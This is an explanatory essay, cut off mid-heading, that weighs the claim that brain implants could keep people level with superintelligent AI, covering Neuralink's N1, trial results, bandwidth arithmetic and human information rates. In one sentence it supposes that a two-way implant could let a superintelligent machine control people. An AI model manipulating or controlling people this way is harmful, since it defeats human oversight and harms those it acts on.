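# Can brain implants keep humans level with superintelligent AI? The scientific objections

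## The claim that brain implants will let people keep up with AI

A brain-computer interface (BCI) connects the brain to a computer by recording brain activity, stimulating the brain, or both. Some BCIs rest on the scalp. An implant is a BCI inside the skull, where its sensors can sit next to individual brain cells. Researchers have worked on implants for decades, mainly to let people with paralysis move a cursor or a robotic arm. Several companies now hope to sell implants, and the best known is Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016.

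Musk and others in the technology industry expect AI systems to become far more capable than people, and they think implants could also raise the abilities of healthy people enough to keep pace. Neuroscientists and philosophers have disputed most parts of this enhancement claim.

A superintelligence is a machine that far outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual field. A chess program does not qualify, because it beats everyone at only one thing. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, an interview from August 2024, Musk reserves the term for an AI smarter than all humans combined, and adds that each of those eight billion people already works with the help of a computer. A person with an implant would find it harder to keep up with a superintelligence as Musk defines it, so an objection that succeeds under the first definition also succeeds under his.

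### From a neuron to a cursor

Neurons are the cells that carry signals in the brain. At rest, a neuron keeps a small voltage difference between its inside and outside. When signals from other cells push that voltage past a threshold, channels in the neuron's membrane open and charged particles flow through. The voltage jumps and falls back in about a thousandth of a second, which is called a spike. A given neuron's spikes all look much alike, so reading the brain is mostly a matter of knowing which neurons are spiking and how often.

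An electrode is a small metal contact that picks up these voltage changes. DJ Seo, one of Neuralink's founders, said in the same Lex Fridman Podcast interview that it must be within about 100 micrometres of a neuron, roughly the width of a human hair, to pick out that neuron's spikes. A cube of brain tissue with sides of that length holds around 40 neurons, but an electrode there usually registers only a handful because most of them are silent most of the time. Sensors on the scalp or the surface of the brain pick up the summed activity of many cells. Seo compares them to a microphone outside a football stadium, which picks up the cheers, and so gives a rough idea of who is winning, but not what the players say to each other.

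Researchers have been reading single neurons for decades. In 1969 Eberhard Fetz, at the University of Washington, rewarded monkeys with food when one chosen neuron fired faster, and the monkeys learned to raise its firing at will. The Utah array, a silicon square with 100 needles that dates from 1992, was long the standard tool in human research. Kahn and Vanian note in *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk’s mysterious brain chip startup* (2022) that the brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even a perfect Utah array would reach only a tiny fraction of them.

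Neuralink's device, the N1, has about ten times as many contacts. It is a disc the size of a coin that fills a hole in the skull, and according to Neuralink it records through 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. A surgical robot sews the threads three to five millimetres deep into the motor cortex, the region in which intentions to move take shape. The path from there to a moving cursor, as Seo describes it, runs like this:

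1. The N1 measures the voltage at every electrode just under 20,000 times a second and stores each measurement as a ten-digit binary number. Over 1,024 electrodes that comes to about 200 million binary digits a second.
2. Sending all of this by radio would take power, and power makes heat, which the surrounding tissue tolerates badly. A chip in the implant therefore searches the signal for spikes and discards nearly everything else.
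3. The implant transmits the spikes over Bluetooth to a phone or computer.
4. A decoder, the software that turns recorded neural activity into cursor movements, words or commands, works out which way the person meant to move and whether they meant to click.

The last step relies on the fact that many neurons in the motor cortex have a preferred direction, which Apostolos Georgopoulos discovered in monkeys in the 1980s. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that one neuron fires 30 times a second when a person tries to move their hand right, 10 times when they try to move it left, and 20 times for either up or down. Its firing rate can't distinguish up from down, so the decoder also needs a neuron that prefers "up". A weighted sum over many such cells gives a usable estimate of direction. To find the weights, engineers ask the participant to attempt a series of known movements and fit the decoder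 to the activity that accompanies each one. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, a running file on the company's announcements, participants at first try to move a hand, and after some minutes they stop thinking about the hand and the cursor goes where they want it.

The N1 picks up intended movement, not thought in general. Most speech implants similarly decode attempted speech, meaning speech a person tries to produce whether or not the muscles respond.

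Sending signals into the brain requires stimulation, which means driving neurons with current, light or ultrasound. Doctors already use it to treat Parkinson's disease. Seo says that the N1's electrodes can stimulate as well as record, and Neuralink's second product, Blindsight, is meant to give blind people some vision by stimulating the visual cortex. But the more ambitious forms of the enhancement claim require implants to give people knowledge, which is much harder than making a patch of neurons fire.

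### How Musk and others have put it

Musk made the argument in public on 13 February 2017, at the World Government Summit in Dubai. He described a fast interface to the brain as something that could bring about a symbiosis of human and machine intelligence and "maybe solves the control problem and the usefulness problem" (Fortune, 2017). The control problem is how to keep machines that are more capable than people doing what people want. The usefulness problem is what people would still be good for. He said the main obstacle was bandwidth, the speed of the connection, especially for output. According to CNBC Africa, he said that computers communicate at a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten. (A bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true.) If that comparison were fair, computers would be a hundred billion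 times faster.

Musk returned to the subject often. In an interview on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, which The Singju Post dates to 7 September 2018, he again said that the slow link between people and their devices needed fixing. That year he also described Neuralink's ultimate goal as a long-term symbiosis with AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019). His best-known line comes from the company's launch event in San Francisco in July 2019, where he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that with a high-bandwidth interface "we can actually go along for the ride". Verdict gives the passage at length, including his remark that people would then have the option of merging with AI, and SiliconANGLE (2019) reported it the day after the event. A year later, at a demonstration with pigs, he called a good symbiosis important "from an existential threat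 perspective" and hoped for a future controlled by the combined will of the people of Earth, according to HealthExec's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink has healthcare AI on the brain*.

In the 2024 interview, Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that an AI communicating at terabits per second with a person who manages a few bits per second might as well be "talking to a tree". He expected implants to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit within five years. In his newest statement, a post of 30 October 2026 reproduced in El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma*, Musk wrote that output will "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". The post accompanied news of a trial participant who had reached 75 words per minute, about half the pace of ordinary conversation.

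Over these nine years, the promise has changed more than the vocabulary. The talk in Dubai was about control over AI. At the launch event, the promise was that people could go along with AI, which they could do without controlling it or being useful. In 2024 Musk suggested that humans might serve as a "source of will", with AI working to satisfy the drives of the limbic system, an evolutionarily old part of the brain involved in appetite and emotion. The October 2026 post is only about output speed. A very fast output link could be built and still fulfil none of the earlier promises.

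The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument well before Neuralink existed, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects that in the 2030s microscopic robots will enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the outer layer that does most of our reasoning, to computers in the cloud. Unlike Musk, he wants the cloud to act as additional layers of cortex, which would give a person more capacity for thought as well as faster communication.

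Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a 2017 essay called *The Merge* that some form of merger with AI was probably the best outcome for humanity, and that phones and social media had already begun it. Kahn and Vanian report that Altman was an early backer of Neuralink. He has since co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs, which introduced itself in January 2026 with OpenAI among its investors. The company says its mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence, and it hopes to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes in brain tissue. Its name uses Silicon Valley's usual word for the idea, which Vance's magazine profile of Neuralink's first patient, also called *The Merge*, explains as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one.

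### Where human trials stand

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, was paralysed from the neck down in a swimming accident and received his implant on 28 January 2024. Neuralink counted 21 participants on 28 January 2026, and by 25 November 2026 the number had passed 30, according to Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The company has opened trials in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates. Most of these trials test whether the implant is safe and whether people can control a computer with it. One American trial adds a robotic arm, and another, VOICE, tries to restore speech.

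All of these trials are in patients, and no healthy volunteer has received an N1 in any trial that Neuralink has announced. The British trial enrolled seven people whose condition makes it very hard or impossible to use a computer, phone or tablet by hand, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. It is an early feasibility study, in which researchers look for basic safety and signs that a device works at all.

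The results are considerable for the participants. According to Neuralink figures collected by Tesla Mag, several have reached 8 to 10 bits per second on a cursor task, about the rate of an able-bodied person using a mouse, and one exceeded 10 in the first week. Participants have also typed up to 40 words per minute by assigning letters to ten imagined fingers. Neuralink reports no serious adverse event from the device, but in the weeks after Arbaugh's surgery, some of the implant's threads pulled back from his brain, leaving fewer usable electrodes. Engineers recovered much of the performance by changing how the software handled the signal.

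An implant that matches a hand on a mouse is an enormous gain for someone who cannot move a hand, but it offers nothing to someone who can, and 40 words per minute is the speed of an ordinary typist. The trials so far show that an implant can bring people with paralysis up to roughly the normal rate, but they have hardly begun to test whether it can go far beyond that.

No regulator has approved the N1 for sale. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, a pivotal trial, meaning one large and strict enough to support an application to market the device. The trial will measure how well participants control digital devices, with an emphasis on daily independence, as Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports. Participants must have severe paralysis from ALS, a disease that destroys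 the nerve cells behind voluntary movement. They must also have little or no use of their hands, have a reliable caregiver and be available for about 24 months, according to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026). After the trial Neuralink must still apply for premarket approval, and the FDA's review of a new kind of brain implant may take another 12 to 18 months. If Neuralink waits for the full 24 months of data before applying, sales to ALS patients are unlikely to start before the end of 2029, but applying with earlier data would shorten the wait.

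Healthy people would get implants later still, and Musk is more cautious about this than his slogans suggest. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that any new device carries some unavoidable risk, so the first users should be those with the most to gain. He said it would make sense to aim for augmentation only when thousands of people have used implants for years at minimal risk. The thirty-odd participants so far, nearly all with under three years of use, are a long way from that. But Musk also wants to give patients a communication rate above the normal human one, since they are having surgery anyway. If an implant ever lets someone communicate faster than a fast talker, the first person to show it may well be someone with paralysis, and that evidence could come years before healthy people get implants.

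### The six premises

The proponents' case is scattered over talks, interviews and posts. Assembled into one argument, it needs six premises:

1. The slow link between brain and machine is what holds people back.
2. Implants can read out far more than speech or typing conveys.
3. Implants can put knowledge and skill into the brain.
4. A faster link makes people think better.
5. The resulting hybrid, a person and an AI system working as one unit, stays level with AI alone.
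6. All of this happens in time, before AI has left people behind.

Premise 1, the argument of the Dubai talk, depends on whether the mind works much faster than the fingers and tongue can express its thoughts. If it does, an implant could convey thoughts that are now held up, but if the mind settles on things only about as fast as the fingers type, an implant would have little more to transmit.

Premise 2 is what Musk promised in October 2026, and the only one of the six that the current trials bear on directly. Premise 3 covers the other direction, from computer to brain. Musk has spoken of sending information that way and of saving memories to revisit later, but the current N1 trials are designed to record from the brain.

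Proponents seldom state premise 4, though their claim fails without something like it. When Fridman asked whether adding electrodes would bring sudden leaps in capability, Musk said yes. But a few minutes later he gave a reason to doubt it. He said that having to compress a thought into a few words may be good for people, because it forces them to work out what is essential, and that with a higher data rate they would very probably become more verbose. So even Musk, the chief advocate of bandwidth, sees a difference between saying more and thinking better.

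Premise 5 concerns the marginal human contribution, which is how much better a person connected by an implant to a superintelligent AI would perform than the same AI working alone. Comparing this hybrid with an unaided human doesn't measure that contribution, because the AI would outperform any unaided human by itself. If the contribution is zero, the hybrid keeps up only in the sense that its AI does.

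The premises are not equally important. A proponent could give up premise 3 and argue that nobody needs knowledge in their head if they can consult a machine instantly, much as few people now memorise telephone numbers. But the knowing would then happen in the machine, which makes premise 5 harder to defend. Premises 1 and 2 could both be true and the enhancement claim still false, since a person might dictate to an AI at a thousand words a minute without adding anything to what it had already worked out. Kurzweil depends less than Musk on premise 1 because he means to add thinking capacity outside the skull. He therefore depends more on premise 5, since it becomes harder to say what the original brain adds as more of the thinking takes place in the cloud.

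### Who disputes which premise

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of Caltech dispute premise 1. They hold that the brain itself is the slow part, since human behaviour of every kind seems to run at around ten bits per second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related point about premise 4 in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that the eyes already deliver a great deal of data, and that more would do little for thinking unless the brain also got better at making sense of it.

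Neuroscientists dispute premises 2 and 3. Christof Koch of the Allen Institute for Brain Science told Kahn and Vanian that Neuralink, unlike Tesla or SpaceX, faces "fundamental science problems" and not just engineering problems. *Elon Musk claims Neuralink’s brain implants will ‘save’ memories like photos* (Kahn, Vanian and Khan, 2022) says that typing or playing a video game by thought may be feasible, but that scientists do not know how to interpret the brain activity behind complex, conceptual thoughts.

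The same three journalists raise a difficulty for premise 5. A two-way link could let a superintelligent machine control people as easily as it could let people control the machine. This is a fair objection to the 2017 hope that implants might solve the control problem, and it grows stronger as implants get better at stimulating the brain. The philosopher Susan Schneider worries about whether a person who merged with a machine would survive as the same person.

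On premise 6, Kenneth Shepard, a BCI researcher at Columbia University, told Axios that surgical implants in healthy people were unlikely in the near future, because the FDA requires benefits that far outweigh the risks and brain surgery is risky. Musk also weighs benefits against risks when considering who should get implants first, so the two differ mainly over how soon the risk will fall. Tim Hanson, a member of Neuralink's founding team who left in 2018, said that engineers had to settle electrode designs in days or weeks, while the animal studies that should have guided them took months or years.

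Hardly any of these people doubt that implants are good for patients. Koch called the N1 and its surgical robot "damn impressive". Shepard thought approval for blindness or paralysis much more likely than approval for healthy users. Kahn and colleagues judged that restoring movement to people with spinal injuries was well within reach, though they said it was unclear how much function would return and how safe the implants would be in the long term. The medical work has critics too. James Wu, a neuroscientist and technologist quoted by Kahn and Vanian, complained that Neuralink was putting its money into implants that the average patient with a disability would realistically never get to use unless health care systems changed. That complaint is about access to the device and is compatible with believing all six premises. A person who rejects all six could still want the LINK trial to succeed.

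## What "bandwidth" measures

In Dubai, Musk compared a computer's trillion bits per second with the roughly ten bits per second of a person typing on a phone. The computer's figure includes every binary digit sent down a cable, whatever it represents, while the person's includes only the text they type. If we counted every electrical event in the typist's brain, the human figure would be enormous too. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much an implant could speed anyone up.

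In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) distinguishes three quantities often called "bandwidth". Interface capacity is how much neural signal a device can record or stimulate, which depends on its electrodes and their resolution. Decodable information is how many different neural states a system can tell apart in a given time. The third quantity is what a person can select, confirm and express. Measured in bits per second, it is the behavioural information rate, the rate at which a person's choices determine the outcome of a task. Pressing a key harder than necessary doesn't increase this rate, because it produces the same letter.

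Jiang disputes the assumption that all three rise together. Jiang expects large gains at first, when an implant bypasses damaged nerves and better recordings reduce errors, and smaller ones later, when the limit becomes how quickly the person forms and confirms something to express. Jiang argues this rather than measuring it, and grants that nobody knows how fast a hidden stream of plans inside the brain might run. MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk wants more bandwidth between people and machines* (2023) made a similar distinction after Musk wrote of raising bandwidth a thousandfold or more. The magazine's reporter spoke to several scientists and concluded that machines can read from the brain faster, but that the idea that an implant would speed up communication between two people was "largely hogwash".

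Part of Jiang's case needs no facts about the brain at all, because it follows from what information is.

### Bits per selection

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory in 1948, measured information by how much uncertainty a message removes. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits. Learning which of 32 equally likely symbols someone picked gives 5 bits, because five yes-or-no questions that each halve the options would identify it. Predictable choices carry less information, so a choice between "on" and "off" that comes out "on" nine times out of ten carries only 0.47 bits on average.

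A decoder makes mistakes, so less information arrives than the person sent. Shannon's measure for this case is mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the person's choice before the decoder gives its answer, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. BCI researchers usually work it out with a shortcut, which Arslan and Sinha (2023), in *Information Transfer Rate in BCIs*, derive from Shannon's definition:

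B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(N − 1)]

Here N is the number of targets, P is the probability that the decoder picks the right one, and B is the number of bits per selection. The first term is the information a perfect decoder would deliver, and the other two subtract the information lost to errors. With 32 targets and 90% accuracy, the first term is 5, the second is about −0.14 and the third is about −0.83, so B is about 4.0 bits. One error in ten removes about a fifth of the information because the recipient doesn't know which selections are wrong. If the decoder guesses at random, P is 1/32 and B is zero. To get bits per second, researchers divide B by the time each selection takes.

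Suppose engineers replace this implant with a flawless one that has a million electrodes. P rises to 1 and B rises from 4 bits to 5. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty in the choice, so adding more electrodes can't raise B any further. Going beyond 5 bits per selection requires a longer menu. A better implant can allow more selections per second by shortening the delay between making a choice and registering it, but once that delay is gone, the person has to choose faster.

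### From 200 million binary digits to ten bits

The N1's 1,024 electrodes produce 200 million binary digits each second, which are decoded into cursor control that scores around 8 to 10 bits per second. The raw data rate is some 20 million times the useful output.

A binary digit of storage is not a bit of information about what someone wants, so that gap does not measure unexpressed thought. An electrode in dead tissue would also produce 200,000 digits a second. Even good electrodes pick up a lot of noise, and the rest of their signal partly repeats what neighbouring electrodes record.

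A simple model illustrates how much the repetition matters. Suppose that n electrodes all measure one quantity, such as the intended speed of the cursor, and that each adds its own independent noise as strong as the signal. If the signal and noise both follow bell curves, Shannon's theory gives ½ log₂(1 + n) bits per measurement. One electrode then provides 0.5 bits, ten provide 1.7, a hundred provide 3.3 and a thousand provide 5.0, so a thousand times as many electrodes provide about ten times as much information.

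Real electrodes can do better than this if each new one picks up something different, such as the movement of another finger. There is some evidence that they do. In a motor cortex study that Neuralink announced in January 2026, estimates of dimensionality, roughly the number of independent patterns in the activity, kept growing with the number of neurons recorded. This growth doesn't by itself show that a person can use the extra patterns.

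Noland Arbaugh's scores show that output can depend only loosely on electrode count. According to Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024), he reached 4.6 bits per second in his first research session and soon about 8. His daily best fell to about 2 after the threads pulled back, but the software changes returned it to around 8 with fewer working electrodes than he had started with. Neuralink's current record also came from better software. CHIP's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) reports that a participant known as P15 reached 11.32 bits per second in October 2026, up from a previous best of 10.39, after the company had trained its decoding software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its trials.

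### What a Webgrid score counts

All of these scores come from clicking squares on a grid, and Neuralink calls its version of the game Webgrid. The player clicks targets as fast as possible while trying not to misclick. Neuralink computes the score from the net number of correct targets per minute, the grid size and the number of click types, according to *Play Webgrid*.

On the simplest reading, a correct click on a 35-by-35 grid selects one of 1,225 squares and so conveys log₂ 1,225, or about 10.3 bits. A score of 10 bits per second then means roughly one net correct click per second. Having to choose the correct click type from three would add at most another 1.6 bits per click.

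Musk's 2024 forecast of a megabit per second would require about 97,000 correct clicks every second on that grid. The N1 already digitises data at 200 times that rate, but Musk evidently meant the user's output rather than the interface's capacity, because he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a megabit would be faster than any human could type or speak. It is hard to think of a task in which a person could make choices at anything like that rate.

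A score based on net correct targets subtracts misclicks, which is sensible for a typing device because deleting a wrong letter requires another selection. But this score departs from the standard formula when accuracy is poor. If a decoder finds the right one of 32 targets half the time, the formula gives it 1.5 bits per selection, while the net score is zero. At 90% accuracy, both methods give about 4.0 bits.

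Progress on grid tasks has still been fast. In 2017, three participants in a Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink describes its 11.32 as better than most able-bodied people manage, though CHIP cautions that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, so the figure shouldn't be compared with those from every other experiment. The company is also testing a cursor that jumps straight to the intended target. If part of the present limit lies in steering the cursor, that design could push scores well above what a mouse allows. Those scores still wouldn't measure how quickly a player can work out what to express, which matters for the enhancement claim, because the computer sets the target in Webgrid.

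### Two hundred bits per second from a sheep

Paradromics, a company in Austin, Texas, reports a rate about twenty times higher for its own implant, Connexus, measured with a benchmark called SONIC. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. The researchers recorded through 421 channels from the auditory cortex, the region that processes sound, in two sheep. They played rapid sequences of pure tones and used a neural network to predict each tone from the activity 10 to 60 milliseconds after it began. The mutual information between the tones and the predictions averaged 202 bits per second in one sheep and 230 in the other. The rate peaked with tones of about 10 milliseconds. At a hundred tones per second, 200 bits per second is two bits per tone, the information needed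 to identify one of four equally likely tones without error.

The experimenters controlled the tones and the sheep made no selections, so the score reflects how well the implant distinguishes the states that sound produces in the cortex. SONIC therefore measures decodable information, whereas Webgrid comes much closer to measuring a behavioural information rate. Paradromics' *Think Fast* compares the two anyway and calls Connexus over 20 times faster than the initial reported performance of systems like Neuralink's. It also describes a demonstration that sent text from one computer to another through a sheep, with the text appearing at the pace of a skilled reader. The researchers gave each character its own sequence of five tones, played the sequences to the sheep and turned the decoded tones back into characters.

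SONIC is a well-designed test of hardware. Perkins and colleagues chose the auditory cortex because its activity changes quickly and because sound can supply information fast enough not to be the limiting factor. They also report the delay, which bits per second don't measure. A decoder that waits for a long block of data can have a high bit rate and still be too slow for conversation. In a demonstration by Paradromics, a Super Mario game became clumsy with a delay of 200 milliseconds and unplayable at 500. Connexus reached 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds and stayed above 100 with a delay of 11.

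But SONIC is weak evidence for premise 2, that implants can read out far more than speech or typing conveys. Paradromics itself writes that performance on the benchmark "cannot be expected to generalize directly to other applications". The company is now moving to its first evaluation of Connexus in people, which should give some idea of how much of the 200 bits per second remains when a person has to choose the words.

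### How one experiment can get several scores

The standard formula is exact only if all targets are equally likely, errors spread evenly over the wrong targets, and each selection is independent of the one before. Arslan and Sinha point out that real systems break these conditions. People don't use all letters equally often, and a decoder confuses some pairs of targets more than others. If every error in the example with 32 targets and 90% accuracy landed on the next target along, the true figure would be 4.5 bits rather than 4.0, because anyone who saw the decoder's answer would have only two candidates to consider.

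The choice of what to time can matter far more. In *Estimating and approaching maximum information rate of noninvasive visual brain-computer interface*, Shi, Miao and colleagues (2023) recorded from the scalp while people looked at one of 40 flickering targets. Their best participant reached 97% accuracy from a tenth of a second of signal. By the formula, that is just under 5 bits per selection, which gives the 50 bits per second that the researchers report as a record. That figure leaves out the time needed to find the next character. When eight people spelled out a phrase without cues, with one second allowed for each shift of gaze, they averaged 3.7 bits per second. Excluding that second raises the average for the same sessions to 16.9. Both figures are correct, but 3.7 is the better guide to how fast someone could write with the system.

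Neuroscientists have also disagreed about what counts as a choice. In 2013 Edward Tehovnik and colleagues reviewed experiments in which monkeys or people moved a cursor to targets using brain activity alone. For each experiment, they put the number of targets and the percentage of correct trials into the standard formula. The resulting rates were very low, including 0.03 to 0.17 bits per second for one experiment from Miguel Nicolelis's laboratory at Duke University. They argued that implants were not a reasonable option for paralysed people.

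Nicolelis's group replied that Tehovnik's group had used the wrong N. In one experiment the target appeared at one of eight positions, but the screen showed only that target, and the monkey could move the cursor across the other seven positions without penalty. It failed only if it ran out of time. A cursor moving at random, which conveys no information, would often have succeeded, so the monkey was not choosing among eight options as the formula requires. In other work the target could appear at any angle, which would make both N and the information rate infinite.

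In their own experiment, monkeys explored three targets to find the one with a particular artificial texture, which the researchers created by stimulating the brain. The group treated each visit as a one-bit decision to stay or leave, taking about half a second, and arrived at roughly 2 bits per second. That estimate is rough, and it comes from people defending their own work, but their objection to the choice of N seems right. The same animals doing the same task scored 0.03 or 2 bits per second, depending on what the analyst assumed they were deciding. Webgrid avoids this fault because a click on a wrong square counts against the player.

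### Why more electrodes still help

Measuring a low-rate output can still require a precise sensor. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle, who founded and runs Paradromics, compares an implant to a police speed camera. The camera needs a sharp picture to make out a licence plate, but once software has read the plate, each character takes only 8 bits to send to the billing department, so a seven-character plate takes 56. A camera with only 56 pixels couldn't have read the plate, though. For the same reason, the slow rate at which people make decisions doesn't mean that a headband on the scalp could detect all of them.

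Angle sells high-data-rate implants, so he has an interest in this conclusion. But he also concedes the point most damaging to the enhancement claim, which is that if human behaviour really runs at 10 to 50 bits per second, a 100-bit-per-second telephone modem from 1959 could transmit everything a person wants to do. Jiang doubts that people could ever express themselves orders of magnitude faster, but he agrees with Angle about the sensor. The activity behind a simple choice is noisy and spread over many neurons, so recovering a few bits reliably may require vastly more raw data.

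Researchers have disagreed about how much information each extra electrode adds. Tehovnik's group thought that the information levels off beyond about 50 neurons, while Nicolelis's group held that it keeps rising, roughly with the logarithm of the number recorded. The sheep data favour continued growth. When Perkins and colleagues discarded channels at random, the rate depended on how many they kept, well beyond the first 50. They write that capacity beyond what an application strictly needs could, among other things, reduce errors, shorten delays and allow control of more than one thing at once.

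Patients would notice these gains. A system with little bandwidth may distinguish only a few commands, such as left, right, click and stop. With richer recordings, as Jiang describes, a decoder can estimate the path, speed and force of a movement and the shape of a grip, and the user can correct the movement while it is under way. Angle adds that people want to feel they are making the movement themselves, which they don't get from telling a robot to bring a drink to their mouth. Neuralink plans to go from about 1,000 electrodes to 3,000, according to Tesla Mag (2026). That could help someone steering a robotic arm a good deal, even if it never helps people with working hands type faster.

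## How fast people take in, choose and express information

Once an implant has removed the delay between a choice and its effect, its user can send more information only by choosing faster. Psychologists have been measuring human choices in bits per second since the early 1950s. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, combine these results with records from memory contests and video games, and conclude that almost every kind of human behaviour carries about ten bits per second. If they are right, premise 1 is doubtful, because the link between brain and machine is already about as fast as the mind that uses it.

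### The typist

Meister wanted a figure for an introductory neuroscience class and found that nobody had established one, according to The New York Times (2024). Establishing one is difficult partly because behaviour has no natural unit. Someone who films a typist can measure the position of each finger in centimetres or in thousandths of a millimetre, and the finer the measurement, the more bits the film seems to contain.

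Zheng and Meister get round this by fixing a task first, such as copying a manuscript, and treating whatever doesn't affect the result as noise. The rate is then Shannon's mutual information,

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second, and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the task and everything the person has done so far. When a typist makes no mistakes, the second term is zero.

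An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second. At five characters per word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. With 26 letters and a space to choose from, each keystroke might seem to carry log₂27, or nearly 5 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and Shannon's work in 1951 put the information at only about 1 bit per character. This gives

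2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Typists rely on the predictability of ordinary text and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Ten bits per second is also an expert typist's rate. The typing speeds come from a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, who averaged 51 words a minute, or about 4 bits per second by the same arithmetic.

People may express information faster by speaking than by typing, since fingers did not evolve for typing. A comfortable pace for narration in English is 160 words a minute, or 13 bits per second.

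### Perception without movement

Fingers and voice both need muscles, so Zheng and Meister use blindfolded speedcubing to estimate how fast people take in information when muscles don't slow them down. A competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. Tommy Cherry set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, about 5.5 of which he spent looking at the cube. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or about 2⁶⁵, so he took in 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. He spent the other 7.3 seconds turning the cube, a rate of about 9 bits per second. Competitors generally divide their time about equally between looking and turning, whereas looking would be expected to take far less time if the hands were the bottleneck.

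The cuber also has to store the arrangement, so short-term memory may limit the rate. Memory contests partly test this. In Speed Cards, a contestant inspects a shuffled deck and must wait until five minutes after first seeing it to start recalling its order. A deck has 52! possible orders, about 2²²⁶, and the record holder in 2018 inspected it for 12.74 seconds, a rate of just under 18 bits per second. Holding the information for five minutes instead of ten seconds did not lower the rate. In another event, the record is 1,467 binary digits memorised in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second.

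The check is only partial because the contestants still had to memorise what they saw. The only way to verify what people have perceived is to ask them to report some of it. Zheng and Meister's table includes one task that requires very little memory, and it has the highest rate in the table. In 1956 George Sziklai showed 50 people a frame of 16 line drawings for half a second. Most could name two of the objects. If each name is a choice among a thousand common nouns, it carries 10 bits, so two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. Perception may therefore be a few times faster than memorising. But the viewers probably kept working out what they had seen after the picture vanished, in which case 40 bits per second is too high.

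### From 5 bits per second to 50

"Ten" is a round number for a band of results. The main entries in the table are these:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Copy typing | 10 |
| Fast, accurate arm movements in the laboratory | 10–12 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
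| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speech in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The second row comes from an experiment by William Hick in 1952, in which people had two to ten lights to respond to. Reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lights. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment a year later and found that each extra bit of information added about the same amount of time. Doubling the number of lights adds one bit, which takes a fifth of a second at 5 bits per second.

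Speech appears twice, at 13 bits per second for listening and 39 for talking, although a listener hears exactly what a talker says. The figures differ because they allow for different amounts of predictability. Christophe Coupé and colleagues got 39 by multiplying the information in an average syllable by the number of syllables per second. The result hardly varies between languages, because those spoken faster carry less information per syllable. But this method leaves out much of what a listener can predict from the rest of the sentence and the topic, and Zheng and Meister note that the true rate must be lower. Their own figure of 13 uses Shannon's 1 bit per character, which does allow for that context. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) reports that Bergey and DeDeo also reached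 about 13, using a separate method that counts information at the level of words. The lower figure is better for a listener who knows the language well, as any advanced AI would.

The reading rate may also be lower than the table suggests. Zheng and Meister assume that each glance takes in seven to nine letters and lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives 238 words a minute as the usual speed for non-fiction, which would be about 20 bits per second at five characters per word and one bit per character.

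Their estimate that the best Tetris players process about 7 bits per second is too low. On their own assumptions, a T-shaped piece has 36 possible placements, or 5.2 bits, and a top player places three or four pieces a second, which gives 16 to 21 bits per second. They seem to have multiplied the placements by the pieces per second before taking the logarithm. The 16 to 21 range is an upper bound, since good players don't treat all placements as equally likely.

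Corrections like these change single entries by a factor of two or three, and Zheng and Meister acknowledge that many of the numbers are rough, but none of the corrections brings any activity near 100 bits per second. Zheng and Meister found one report of a rate that high. In 1970, two psychologists reported that a woman could study a pattern of 10,000 random dots with one eye for two minutes and, on another day, fuse it in her mind with a second pattern shown to the other eye. Taking in every dot would require about 100 bits per second. Zheng and Meister know of no later study that supports the claim, and they doubt it.

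### A billion bits in

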